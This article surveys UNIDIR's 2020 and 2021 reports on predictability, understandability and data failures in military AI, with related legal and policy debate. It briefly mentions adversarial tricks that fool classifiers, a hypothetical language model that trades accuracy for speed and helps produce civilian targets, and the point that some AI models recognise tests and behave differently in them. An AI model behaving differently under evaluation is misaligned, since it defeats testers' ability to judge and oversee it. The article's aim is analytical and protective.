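# Giacomo Persi Paoli and UNIDIR's work on predictability, understandability and data in military AI

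## Persi Paoli, UNIDIR and the debate on autonomous weapons

Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons and into the software that helps officers decide what to attack. The law of war holds people responsible for attacks, and lawyers, engineers and diplomats have argued for more than a decade over what that means for these systems. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published two reports on how a commander can answer for a machine whose behaviour nobody, including its makers, can fully foresee or explain. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) is about whether people can predict and understand military AI, and *Known Unknowns* (2021) is about how bad or unfamiliar data make it fail. Arthur Holland Michel wrote both as a researcher in the institute's Security and Technology Programme, which Giacomo Persi Paoli heads.

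Persi Paoli spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy and has a doctorate in economics from the University of Rome, according to UNIDIR's page *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. He first worked for UNIDIR as lead researcher on a project about marking small arms after manufacture, according to a profile from his 2011 visiting fellowship at CIPS, a policy centre in Ottawa. He later joined RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he ran the defence and security technology portfolio and a centre for scenario planning. His official biography gives no date for his move to the UNIDIR programme, but by August 2020 he was its Programme Lead and had written *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020) with Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, the philosopher David Danks and the former Canadian disarmament ambassador Paul Meyer. UNIDIR's staff page, *Our people*, still listed him as head of programme in August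 2026.

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that depends on voluntary contributions. It does research, brings states together to talk and gives them technical advice. None of this is binding, since states negotiate the rules themselves. In its account of the institute's work in 2021, the United Nations (2022) stressed the value of impartial research and of a convener for delicate topics. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft were funding the Security and Technology Programme when the two reports appeared. Microsoft seems to have been a new funder, since *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), an earlier paper from the programme, lists only the four governments in its acknowledgements.

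### Who wrote what

Persi Paoli runs the programme, but UNIDIR credited both reports to Holland Michel, in its press release of 22 September 2020, *Mystery Machines*, and in its announcement of 17 May 2021. Holland Michel had founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in the United States and had written a book on aerial surveillance. He also presented the work to diplomats. UNIDIR's notices for side events in September 2020, August 2021 and September 2021 each list him as a speaker alongside a university researcher, and do not list Persi Paoli.

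UNIDIR's publications also carry a standard notice, found for example in Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stating that the authors are solely responsible for the views expressed and that UNIDIR, its staff and its sponsors may not share them. The two reports are therefore not statements of United Nations policy, nor are they evidence of Persi Paoli's opinions. His documented role is that he led the programme when they were published. *Modernizing Arms Control* is the source for his own views in 2020, though he wrote it with three co-authors.

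Vignard set up UNIDIR's research on autonomy in weapons in 2013 and led it until 2018. UNIDIR's list of its publications (2021) includes a 2016 paper on accidents, which warned that autonomous weapons may fail in ways nobody anticipated and that teaming them with humans would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. Primers on biased algorithms and on data followed in 2018 and 2019.

### The machines and the law

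An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Autonomy is a matter of degree and differs from intelligence. Spazian and colleagues define autonomy as a system's latitude in how it reaches its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best way of reaching them. A crude device can therefore have more autonomy than a sophisticated one. People decide how much autonomy to give a machine, and it does not gain more simply by improving.

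Much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. Programmers write the rules for older software, but in machine learning, engineers collect examples, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers fit them. To build a program that recognises tanks, they might feed it thousands of pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "not a tank". The program then applies whatever pattern it has found to new pictures from a camera or other sensor, without anyone having written down what a tank looks like. As Kostopoulos observed, engineers need data to train the algorithm, and the algorithm then needs fresh data for every decision it makes.

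The most powerful programs of this kind are deep networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers in those calculations, often millions or more. An engineer with access can read every number and still not know why the network identified a particular shape as a tank, because no single number corresponds to a reason that a person would recognise. People call such a network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot make sense of the steps between them.

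Persi Paoli and colleagues also identify a problem peculiar to armed forces. Methods for testing and understanding these systems exist, but they require intrusive access, which military secrecy makes difficult. They use the term "double black boxes" for opaque programs inside organisations that rarely give outsiders access. Some governments use third-party oversight for AI in child welfare and the courts, but Persi Paoli and colleagues think it is unlikely to be feasible for many military systems.

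International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

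These duties require a commander to judge proportionality before the attack, on the information available at the time. The eventual death toll does not by itself determine whether that judgement was lawful. A commander firing an ordinary shell needs to know roughly where it will land and what it will do there. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may know only the area and the type of target, because the machine selects the particular object and the moment of attack. Without a good idea of what it will select, the commander has little basis for judging proportionality. Being able to explain the weapon's behaviour also matters after an unlawful strike, when investigators want to know whether the cause was a bad order, a defect or bad luck.

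Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges each state party to determine, before fielding a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would be lawful. Each state designs its own procedure for this legal review, and many keep it secret. Reviewers have to rely heavily on tests, and Persi Paoli and colleagues doubt that the usual tests work for AI systems, which are more sensitive to context than traditional weapons and more likely to interact with other systems in surprising ways. Makers of driverless cars deal with this by testing the cars extensively on real roads with a human on board, but an army that is not at war cannot readily test its systems in real combat.

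States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The talks began as expert meetings and grew into a group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, which works by consensus. In 2019 the parties to the convention endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control.

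The agreed principle is useful but limited, because it establishes who is responsible for an attack but not how much that person must know about the weapon. Spazian and colleagues drew two contrasting implications from UNIDIR's earlier studies. If a weapon makes many complex choices between the order and its effect, the causal link between the commander's intention and the damage weakens, which could make blame harder to assign. But if the law expects commanders to understand such a weapon and anticipate its behaviour, they may carry a heavier burden than they do with conventional arms.

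The experts had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Spazian and colleagues found three kinds of definition, based on the weapon's technical features, the role left to the human, or the tasks the weapon can carry out alone. Some states wanted a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, with looser rules or none for the rest. The choice of definition would largely determine which weapons such a ban covered.

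### Persi Paoli's position in 2020

*Modernizing Arms Control* is mostly about decision-support software, which can sort through surveillance footage, label a vehicle as a tank, predict an adversary's next move or help a staff choose targets. Diplomats had paid this software little attention because a human always makes the final decision. Persi Paoli and colleagues did not find this reassuring enough, because an officer who receives a distorted classification will make a poor decision without knowing it. Because the software is not a weapon, it also seldom gets the testing and oversight that weapons get, and it can enter service quickly.

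Some of the risks they describe lie in the technology. AI works best where success is easy to define, and military categories are often vague. The same act may look hostile to one observer and helpful to another who knows the local customs, but the program has to classify it as one or the other. Algorithms also reproduce biases in their training data, as predictive policing has shown, and correcting one bias may worsen another. In a fast-moving conflict, the training data may no longer reflect current conditions.

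Users create other risks. Some people accept whatever the machine produces, which psychologists call automation bias, and others reject good advice because it came from an algorithm. The setting also creates risks. An enemy will try to fool the system, and researchers had already altered a plastic turtle so that an image classifier identified it as a rifle. Algorithms can also trigger one another. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automatic trading programs bought and resold shares at prices from one penny to $100,000, and American stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes.

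Nearly all of this evidence is civilian, so applying it to war is an argument by analogy. The analogy is strong for deception, because an enemy has far more reason than a laboratory to fool a classifier. It is weaker for the Flash Crash, because the trading programs all interacted in one connected market, while the systems of rival armies interact only where their forces and sensors do. Still, the Flash Crash is the example behind the report's most interesting idea, which is about escalation. Arms control has traditionally treated safety as a matter of accidents and stability as a matter of deliberate choices, on the assumption that a human decides to escalate. If enough of the work is handed to algorithms whose operators know too little about them, a crisis could escalate without anyone intending it, and accidents would then affect stability as well as safety.

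Persi Paoli and his co-authors reviewed the usual instruments of arms control and did not expect a single, overarching treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future. States had discussed the security of information technology at the United Nations for over two decades without producing a binding agreement or even a definition of a cyber weapon. Verification is another obstacle. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is far from obvious how they would check a decision-making program when no international standard exists for how predictable or explainable it should be.

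They saw more promise in extending existing law. States could agree that decision support counts among the "means or methods of warfare" in Article 36, and would then have to review its legality. Export controls looked problematic. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on sensitive goods, had added intrusion software to its lists, and critics objected that the wording also covered tools that security researchers use to find and fix flaws. Algorithms would be even harder to stop at a border, so the authors turned to hardware and cited an argument for restricting the equipment that makes AI chips before restricting the chips themselves.

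They proposed national directives that define terms and assign responsibility at each stage of a system's life, similar to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The parties to the Geneva convention could draft a model for other states to copy. They also considered off-switches and "return to base" modes, but noted that an automatic switch works only if the system can detect that something has gone wrong, so a human should be able to trigger it too. The certification scheme they sketched includes attacks by a friendly "red team", training for the whole chain of command and a certificate that the authorities renew as the software and its surroundings change.

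The rest of their programme is voluntary. Governments could publish their policies and explain how they conduct legal reviews without disclosing the results. Scientists could exchange unclassified work on the risks of particular uses, perhaps through a neutral research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Under the programme, industry would also play a larger part. By then it held most of the expertise outside government, but it had been noticeably absent from the talks on autonomous weapons. A few like-minded states could start and let others follow.

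The report concedes that soft measures like these are hard to verify and enforce, but favours them because states might actually adopt them. The argument is partly circular. States hesitate over a treaty partly because nobody knows how to verify it, and one reason the report gives for why verification is difficult is that there is no treaty to base it on. Voluntary measures may build the trust needed for a treaty, or they may give governments an excuse to keep delaying one. The preference for voluntary measures also suits technology companies, and Microsoft, whose AI principles the report cites as an example of soft regulation, was one of the programme's funders. However, the report discloses this funding, and its case against waiting for a treaty rests on the record of the cyber talks, which anyone can check.

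Persi Paoli and colleagues proposed technical standards for predictability and explainability, so that in a crisis a government could state that a system's AI complied with a particular explainability standard and others would know what that meant. Such standards require agreed definitions of both terms and a way to measure them, and nobody had yet done that work. They ended by calling for more research on these properties, in weapons as well as in decision support. *The Black Box, Unlocked* appeared the following month, too soon for their call to have prompted it. It begins with what the two terms mean.

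## The 2020 report on predictability and understandability

UNIDIR released *The Black Box, Unlocked* on 22 September 2020, while the GGE on LAWS was meeting in Geneva. Many diplomats regarded predictability and understandability as vital in autonomous weapons, but it was unclear what either word meant for a machine. According to UNIDIR's press release, Holland Michel wanted to clear up that ambiguity. UNIDIR also asked in the release how anyone could measure or enforce an appropriate level of either. The report covers all military AI, including both weapons and software that advises a staff.

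### Three kinds of predictability

Holland Michel distinguishes three of the things people can mean when they call a machine predictable. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission. Predictability of effects is how well they can anticipate the outcome of using it, given the system, the task and the surroundings.

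The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and perform just as it did in trials, so its technical predictability is high. But the people who launch it do not know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot know exactly what it will do there. Holland Michel concludes that every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability, because people use these systems where they cannot foresee every situation. The drone's effects may still be predictable. If it carries only a camera, its operators can be fairly confident of getting a map, whichever route it takes. If it also carries a gun, the outcome depends much more on who is in the tunnels.

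Reliability is different from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) defines it as the extent to which a system does or does not fail, and notes that a failure can be predictable. Suppose soldiers use two systems 1,000 times each. System A makes 50 errors, all of them in fog, while System B makes only 10, but with no pattern that would help anyone avoid them. B is more reliable, with an error rate of 1 per cent against 5 per cent, but A is more predictable. On this record, a commander who keeps A out of fog can expect no errors, whereas one who uses B has to accept a 1 per cent risk every time.

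However, people can find a pattern in failures only if they see enough of them. Fifty errors may reveal the problem with fog, but ten may be too few to reveal whatever is wrong with B. Improving a system's reliability can therefore make its remaining failures harder to study. Mechanical failures are easier to study because, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes, they are typically repeatable, while AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

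Predictability also varies with how people use the system. Its behaviour is easier to predict on a narrow task in familiar surroundings than on an open-ended search through a city. Longer use makes prediction harder because the surroundings have more time to change. A system that keeps learning in the field is also harder to predict because it may come to differ from the one that was reviewed, and Spazian and colleagues warn that the findings of its legal review may need regular revision. When several systems operate together, their interactions can create feedback loops that tests of each one alone would miss. Faults in the data also reduce predictability, and Holland Michel covered them in a separate report in 2021.

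### Understandability and explainability

Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how and why a system acts as it does. Engineers more often use the term explainability, which means the capacity of a system, or of a tool applied to it, to give humans reasons for the system's outputs. Branka Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes Holland Michel's reasons for preferring understandability, the broader term. It covers the person's capacity to understand as well as the system's technical features, and "it does not imply agency on the part of the machine".

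On this definition, measuring a system's understandability requires specifying who is using it. An engineer may easily follow a targeting program that baffles the sergeant who has to operate it. Even a sergeant who can follow it in a quiet command post may lose track of it under fire, with several other screens to watch. Expertise and experience help, as does an interface that shows the relevant information clearly. Trust also matters. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* links both blind faith in a system and rejection of its advice to how designers present the system and the feedback it provides.

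Explanations can also mislead. Wood and Holland Michel both discuss an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An image classifier processed a picture of a dog, and an explanation tool produced two heat maps, one showing the areas that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other showing the areas that counted as evidence for a transverse flute. The maps were very similar. Someone who saw only the husky map might have found it reassuring, although it gave almost no reason to prefer "husky" to "flute".

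A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. Most drivers can predict what their brakes will do but cannot explain how they work, while an engineer who understands the tunnel drone perfectly still cannot predict its route. Much of the later argument over Holland Michel's report is about how far one quality can substitute for the other.

### Before, during and after use

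Before a weapon enters service, its legal reviewers have to anticipate how it will perform in its intended role and model how it could fail and what the failures would do. In a summary of the 2020 report, Spazian and colleagues, including Holland Michel, write that judging precisely whether a weapon will behave in the field as it did in tests requires a high degree of both predictability and understandability. Predictability lets reviewers rely on the test results, and understanding the system may help them notice when it has passed a test for the wrong reason.

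*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines the use of language models, the programs behind chatbots, in military decisions. It accepts that these models may be inherently unpredictable but argues that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Testing has limits, however, because some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently in one. This is a problem for technical predictability, which assumes that behaviour in tests indicates behaviour in use.

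During an operation, a commander needs to anticipate a weapon's effects well enough to decide whether to launch it. Anyone supervising it after launch needs to understand what it is doing in time to intervene. This becomes harder as the system and its surroundings grow more complex.

After an attack, investigators need to know why the system acted as it did and why its actions had the effects they did. They also have to decide whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. This requires some understanding of the system, as well as evidence of how predictable it was when those people decided to use it, because a failure that looks obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious then.

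Holland Michel sets no universal threshold, partly because designers, commanders and investigators need different knowledge and the consequences of a mistake vary from one mission to another. Spazian and colleagues describe predictability and understandability as "not static or universally measurable". Yet according to Marijan, Holland Michel also argues that responsible use requires systems to be highly predictable and understandable. These positions are compatible, but "highly" is so vague that it offers a legal reviewer very little guidance.

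The report ends with five avenues for action, which a contemporary notice, *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, lists as follows:

1. Adopt a common taxonomy and framing of the two qualities.
2. Explore what people outside the military are doing about them.
3. Study the factors that determine appropriate levels of each.
4. Develop standard metrics to grade them.
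5. Assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and account for its unpredictability.

The list is mostly a research agenda. It contains no ban or minimum standard, although the third and fourth items would supply much of what a minimum standard needs. Definitions come first because two governments cannot compare grades unless they grade the same things. Holland Michel discussed that difficulty on the podcast *AI with AI* (2020) two months after publication.

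### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because their effects are indiscriminate. The ban proposed in its *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* would cover weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.

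The ICRC based its rule on the predictability of a weapon's effects, which suits the law's concern with whom and what a weapon harms. A rule requiring users to foresee every action would have been a worse choice because it would have covered all autonomous weapons, which on Holland Michel's account all have some operational unpredictability. But the word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open, and Holland Michel had declined to set a single number for it.

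The law of war already has some rules that rest on qualities this hard to measure. Commanders have to apply the rule of proportionality even though nobody can measure when expected civilian harm is "excessive". But they apply it to a particular attack, with a particular military advantage in view. A ban on a type of weapon has to guide designers and reviewers earlier, when they know less about where and how soldiers will use it. Each government would also be judging its own weapons, often in secret, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about similar weapons and both say that they were complying.

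Holland Michel's report predates the proposal, but it implies that the answer is to develop the metrics and work out what level each use requires. In 2021, Spazian and colleagues still described this as an open technical challenge. They also offered a more immediate approach. In their view, systems that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are in all likelihood not legally permissible, but systems with constrained autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be. A commander can apply such constraints without a general scale of predictability.

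The ICRC proposed similar limits for the autonomous weapons it would not ban, including ones on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use. These limits overlap with the factors that affect predictability. An officer can write a limit such as "two hours" or "this stretch of sea" into an order, and an investigator can check whether it was followed. The proposed ban could work as a legal standard in clear cases, such as a weapon that changes its own targeting rules in the field without review, but it would be much harder to enforce between rival governments. For most weapons, the limits on use would probably protect civilians better.

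### Do soldiers need explanations?

*Article 36's 'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for a legal requirement. Article 36 is a British organisation that works on limiting harm from weapons and is named after the treaty provision on legal reviews. It uses "explicability" to mean that people can understand how a technology works internally, which helps them hold someone accountable for its use. Opacity makes specific outcomes harder to predict and accountability harder to secure, and the organisation considers both problems especially serious in weapons because the harms are so severe.

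Its argument draws on civilian law, which in some places already requires systems to be explicable and people harmed by automated data processing to be given explanations. A similar requirement for weapons would prohibit them from functioning in certain ways. It would also give legal reviewers a basis for scrutinising new technology and make it easier to judge how weapons that remained legal were used. The comparison supports the principle, but a requirement for weapons would be harder to enforce. Someone refused a loan may be able to complain to a regulator with access to the lender's records, but the survivors of an air strike are unlikely to get the attacker's software.

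Wood thinks people overrate explanations, at least in combat. He begins with weapons that already select and attack targets. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, and a ship's close-in defences respond mainly to the speed and heading of an approaching object. Most such weapons use no AI, so explainable AI would not help their users, who need to know when the weapons work and when they do not. Even an opaque program may be acceptable for a task like manoeuvring a jet in a dogfight with other jets, where Wood thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely.

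Wood also replies directly to the tunnel example. He argues that nobody can say in advance exactly what a human soldier will do in an unexplored tunnel, or what a fully deterministic computer will do there, because nobody knows what the computer will encounter. He says the useful question is whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs.

Holland Michel and Wood disagree less than it appears. Holland Michel says that the drone may have high technical predictability, which is close to what Wood asks for. Wood's test also does not give a commander everything they need to predict a weapon's effects. If a weapon reliably attacks any vehicle of a certain shape, the commander still needs to know whether there are buses of that shape in the area.

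Wood's case against explanations in combat is stronger. An unsupervised weapon has nobody there to read its explanations. An explanation prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition that might matter, so it would be either too long to be useful or incomplete. If a human is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the factor that is causing the error, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system.

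Wood would rather have handlers who train with a particular system and learn its habits, as soldiers do with combat dogs. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including one for when food might be nearby and another for when it definitely is. He could describe the second as faster and more frantic, but a stranger would not know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs behave as they do and still be worse than Wood at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor teamwork, and argues that explainable software would not have fixed either.

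*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) develops the handler idea for opaque systems and adds that systems with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as those without. The dog analogy is limited because military systems receive software updates. As Marijan notes, these can change a system's behaviour in ways that are not immediately apparent, so a handler's experience may be out of date after an update. It would also be difficult to give every drone in a large swarm a handler who knew it as well as Wood knows Buddy. Wood assumes that the armies involved act in good faith and that their systems do not learn in the field, so his argument does not cover the cases that would worry a treaty negotiator most.

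Marijan accepts much of what he says about combat, but argues that investigators need some explainability to tell a malfunction from a human decision that may have been a war crime. She cites a distinction by the US National Academies between display transparency, which shows an operator what a system is doing in real time, and explainability, which helps people work out afterwards why the system did it. An operator with seconds to act mainly needs display transparency. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning he wanted to monitor the critical parts of the process without understanding every artificial neuron.

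*The Black Box, Unlocked* also cautions that the tools available for explaining AI systems have limits. One method trains a simpler model to imitate the outputs of an opaque one, but the result is an approximation and may not show what the original is doing. The report therefore recommends much more than explanations, including that operators learn the principles behind their systems and that armies monitor performance in the field and keep responsibilities clear through every update. It also calls for a new approval process before a system is used in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a reconnaissance program developed in Ukraine is sent to a desert.

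All of this could give an army a good understanding of its own equipment, which Marijan calls internal transparency. External transparency, which would let other governments or the public see enough to judge the equipment, is less likely because states fear exposing their technology to rivals. An explicability law could therefore improve a country's own legal reviews but do little to reassure its neighbours.

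William Boothby, formerly deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, returns to the legal question in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and he asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Good test results may not settle the matter, because a system could have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could produce disastrous answers later. Linking several AI systems may make the problem worse, even if people can explain each one separately.

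This is a difficulty for Wood as well, because a handler's confidence also comes from past performance. Someone needs to look for bad reasoning before the system enters service, and Wood agrees that explanations are valuable to designers and troubleshooters. The remaining dispute is mostly about the soldier using the system, and there Wood seems to me to have the better of it, provided that somebody else has done the checking. <br>

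Boothby also considers the objection that humans make mistakes, and replies that people can usually identify and learn from human errors but may not be able to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI process. He does not conclude that every unexplained system is unlawful. Some weapons already have autonomous elements, and he expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage.

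Boothby expects governments to treat trust as a matter of degree and suggests that they may need to set thresholds for different uses. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force would generally require a high score. Commanders could then assume that the systems issued to them were lawful within the stated limits. Boothby makes this conditional on being able to measure trustworthiness, which is much the same problem that Holland Michel had raised in 2020.

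Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform incorrectly, and must test for all of them. Holland Michel's 2021 report gives reasons to doubt that anyone could write such a list.

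## The 2021 report on data failures

An autonomous system acts on the data it collects, so it can do the wrong thing even when every part works. *Known Unknowns*, which UNIDIR published in May 2021, examines this problem in war. According to Holland Michel, such a system performs as it should only if its data are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. That is hard to achieve on a battlefield, where conditions are harsh and keep changing and the enemy tries to interfere.

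He concludes that autonomous systems are certain to fail in some way, but that nobody can foresee how or when. These failures are the "known unknowns" of the title. In UNIDIR's press release he said that all complex weapon systems fail, but that autonomous ones are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is an overstatement, since a rocket can also malfunction in freak weather that its designers never considered. But a program that has to interpret whatever appears in front of its camera can fail in many more ways.

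### Four data issues

Spazian and colleagues write that the most common data issues include a system collecting data that are incomplete, low-quality, false or different from the data engineers used to develop it.

Incomplete data lack something the system needs. Some people hope to make autonomous weapons safer by allowing them to attack only other machines, such as uncrewed drones. Holland Michel pointed out in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* that such a weapon might still attack people because it had collected incomplete data about a building.

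Sensors produce low-quality data when they are dirty, worn, shaking or obscured by smoke. Holland Michel gave *The Economist* an example in a May 2021 article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*. A speck of dust on a sensor might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one in one light but do no harm in another, which would make the fault very hard to find.

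False data often come from the enemy. For example, an autonomous scout might take its location from a nearby phone mast. If the enemy sends it false information through the mast, the scout could mark the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

Popular Science also described two civilian demonstrations. In one, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode sped up. In the other, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified it as an iPod. The magazine's military example was a bomb-clearing robot that ignores an obvious booby trap because someone has written "soccer ball" on it. The two systems tested are now several years old, so the demonstrations are poor evidence of how easy current systems are to fool.

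However, the attacker has a lasting advantage. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, explains in a footnote in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025) that an attacker has to find only one weakness, while the defender can guard only against the weaknesses they already know about.

The fourth issue, a mismatch between development and deployment, can cause a failure even when the data are clear, complete and accurate. Law in Action reproduces an example from *The Economist*, in which an autonomous weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) describes a similar effect in a US Army Research Laboratory experiment. An image classifier did badly on pictures taken from directly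 overhead and improved as the camera moved away and the angle became shallower. The researchers thought this was probably because they had trained it on pictures taken from the ground.

### How one fault spreads

Holland Michel's main example of a spreading error involves a reconnaissance drone. Because of bad data or deliberate deception, the drone reports that an area very probably contains no civilians. The soldiers who receive the report did not see the original data. They have no particular reason to doubt the report, and in a fast-moving fight they may not have time to check it. If they then attack, people in the area may die because of an unarmed drone's error. Holland Michel told Popular Science that errors at any stage, from collecting the data to communicating the result, could have such "cascading effects".

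The law makes this worse in one respect, because a commander judges proportionality on the information available before the attack. A false report that an area is empty can make almost any military advantage seem to justify attacking it. The commander could therefore reason correctly and still order a strike on a crowded street.

A second opinion helps only if it comes from a source that can fail in different ways from the first. Another drone with the same software may well make the same mistake. A human analyst may do better if they look at the original pictures and not just the drone's summary. Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked how a soldier could judge a machine's recommendation without knowing why the machine had made it.

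### What tests can and cannot show

Some errors show up early, and an army that knows about them can fix the program or warn its soldiers. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Popular Science contrasted this error with an infrared sensor that interprets the heat of several radiators as people. If that never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until after the shooting.

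A hypothetical example shows why more testing does not solve the problem. Suppose a targeting system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, its chance of passing them all would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

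But this applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose that 10 per cent of the inputs on the battlefield are of an untested kind, and that the system fails on half of them. Its overall failure rate is then 5 per cent, 50 times the limit that the testers calculated. Another 27,000 failure-free tests under the original conditions would lower that limit to 0.01 per cent but would not change the 5 per cent failure rate. The testers could not have calculated that rate in advance, because they did not know how often untested conditions would arise or how often the system would fail in them.

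An average failure rate of 5 per cent may conceal a much higher rate on some days. If the untested condition is a dust storm that lasts all day, the system might work almost perfectly for nine days and then fail half the time on the tenth. Real tests are also seldom independent, since 3,000 pictures taken in one afternoon on one firing range have a lot in common.

Spazian and colleagues, drawing on *Known Unknowns* and an earlier UNIDIR study of accidents, write that existing tests are poor at finding an autonomous system's weaknesses, estimating how likely each one is to matter, measuring overall reliability, and determining whether operators could respond properly when something goes wrong. In the terms of the 2020 report, the tests cannot fully establish technical predictability.

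### Responsibility for an unforeseen failure

Spazian and colleagues describe a "known unknowns" paradox that arises when an autonomous weapon kills civilians because of an unforeseen data issue. In their view, if the legal review and risk assessment gave the army no specific reason to expect the issue, the army had no duty to guard against it during the mission, and nobody could reasonably blame its members for failing to do so. But the members all knew that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm, even if they could not say when or how it would happen.

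Neither side of the paradox gives a workable rule by itself. If only specific warnings count, an army that tests its weapons less will receive fewer warnings and have more excuses, unless the law also punishes it for testing too little. If a general awareness of failure is enough for blame, commanders would be at fault for every weapons accident, because all weapons sometimes fail.

A reasonable middle course is that a commander who knows a weapon will sometimes misread its surroundings should take general precautions, such as using it for a short time, in a small area with few civilians, and keeping a way to call it off. A commander who instead leaves it over a crowded city for six hours with no means of recall has knowingly taken a risk, even if they could not have predicted the particular misreading. But someone could take all of those precautions and still kill a family, and it is hard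 to see what a court could fairly hold against them.

### Technical and legal remedies

According to UNIDIR, its director, Robin Geiss, recommended *Known Unknowns* particularly for reviews and risk assessments. Spazian and colleagues say the report's remedies begin with examining the whole weapon, not only its AI software. An autonomous weapon also has sensors, moving parts and controls, and a fault in any part can affect the rest.

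Legal reviewers also have to establish whether engineers trained and tested the system in places that closely resemble those where soldiers will use it. They should look for harmful bias and for ways an enemy could corrupt the data. And they have to judge whether users could anticipate a data issue or respond to it in time. A supervisor who has two seconds to notice a misidentified bus may satisfy a rule about human control and still be unable to act in time.

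Spazian and colleagues say that existing testing methods would need a significant overhaul before reviewers could do all this. Technical safeguards can also create problems. Backup systems, for example, make a weapon more complicated and can encourage its operators to trust it too much.

### Learning from each use

Kwik accepts that some first failures are unavoidable but thinks armies could prevent many later ones. He addresses the same problem as *Known Unknowns*, though without naming the report, and uses two invented cases.

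In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because they misread a pattern on traditional local clothing. The army had tested the drones on regional dress, but the error occurs only from one angle. In the second, a language model helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers phrase their requests urgently, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the targets the officers approved were civilians.

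Kwik blames no one for the first deaths in either case, but he objects that both systems stayed in use for a month. Many states would review a weapon again if somebody modified it, but nobody had modified these systems. The drones had the flaw from the start, and the only change was that people could now discover it. For the same reason, forbidding the systems to learn in the field would not have helped.

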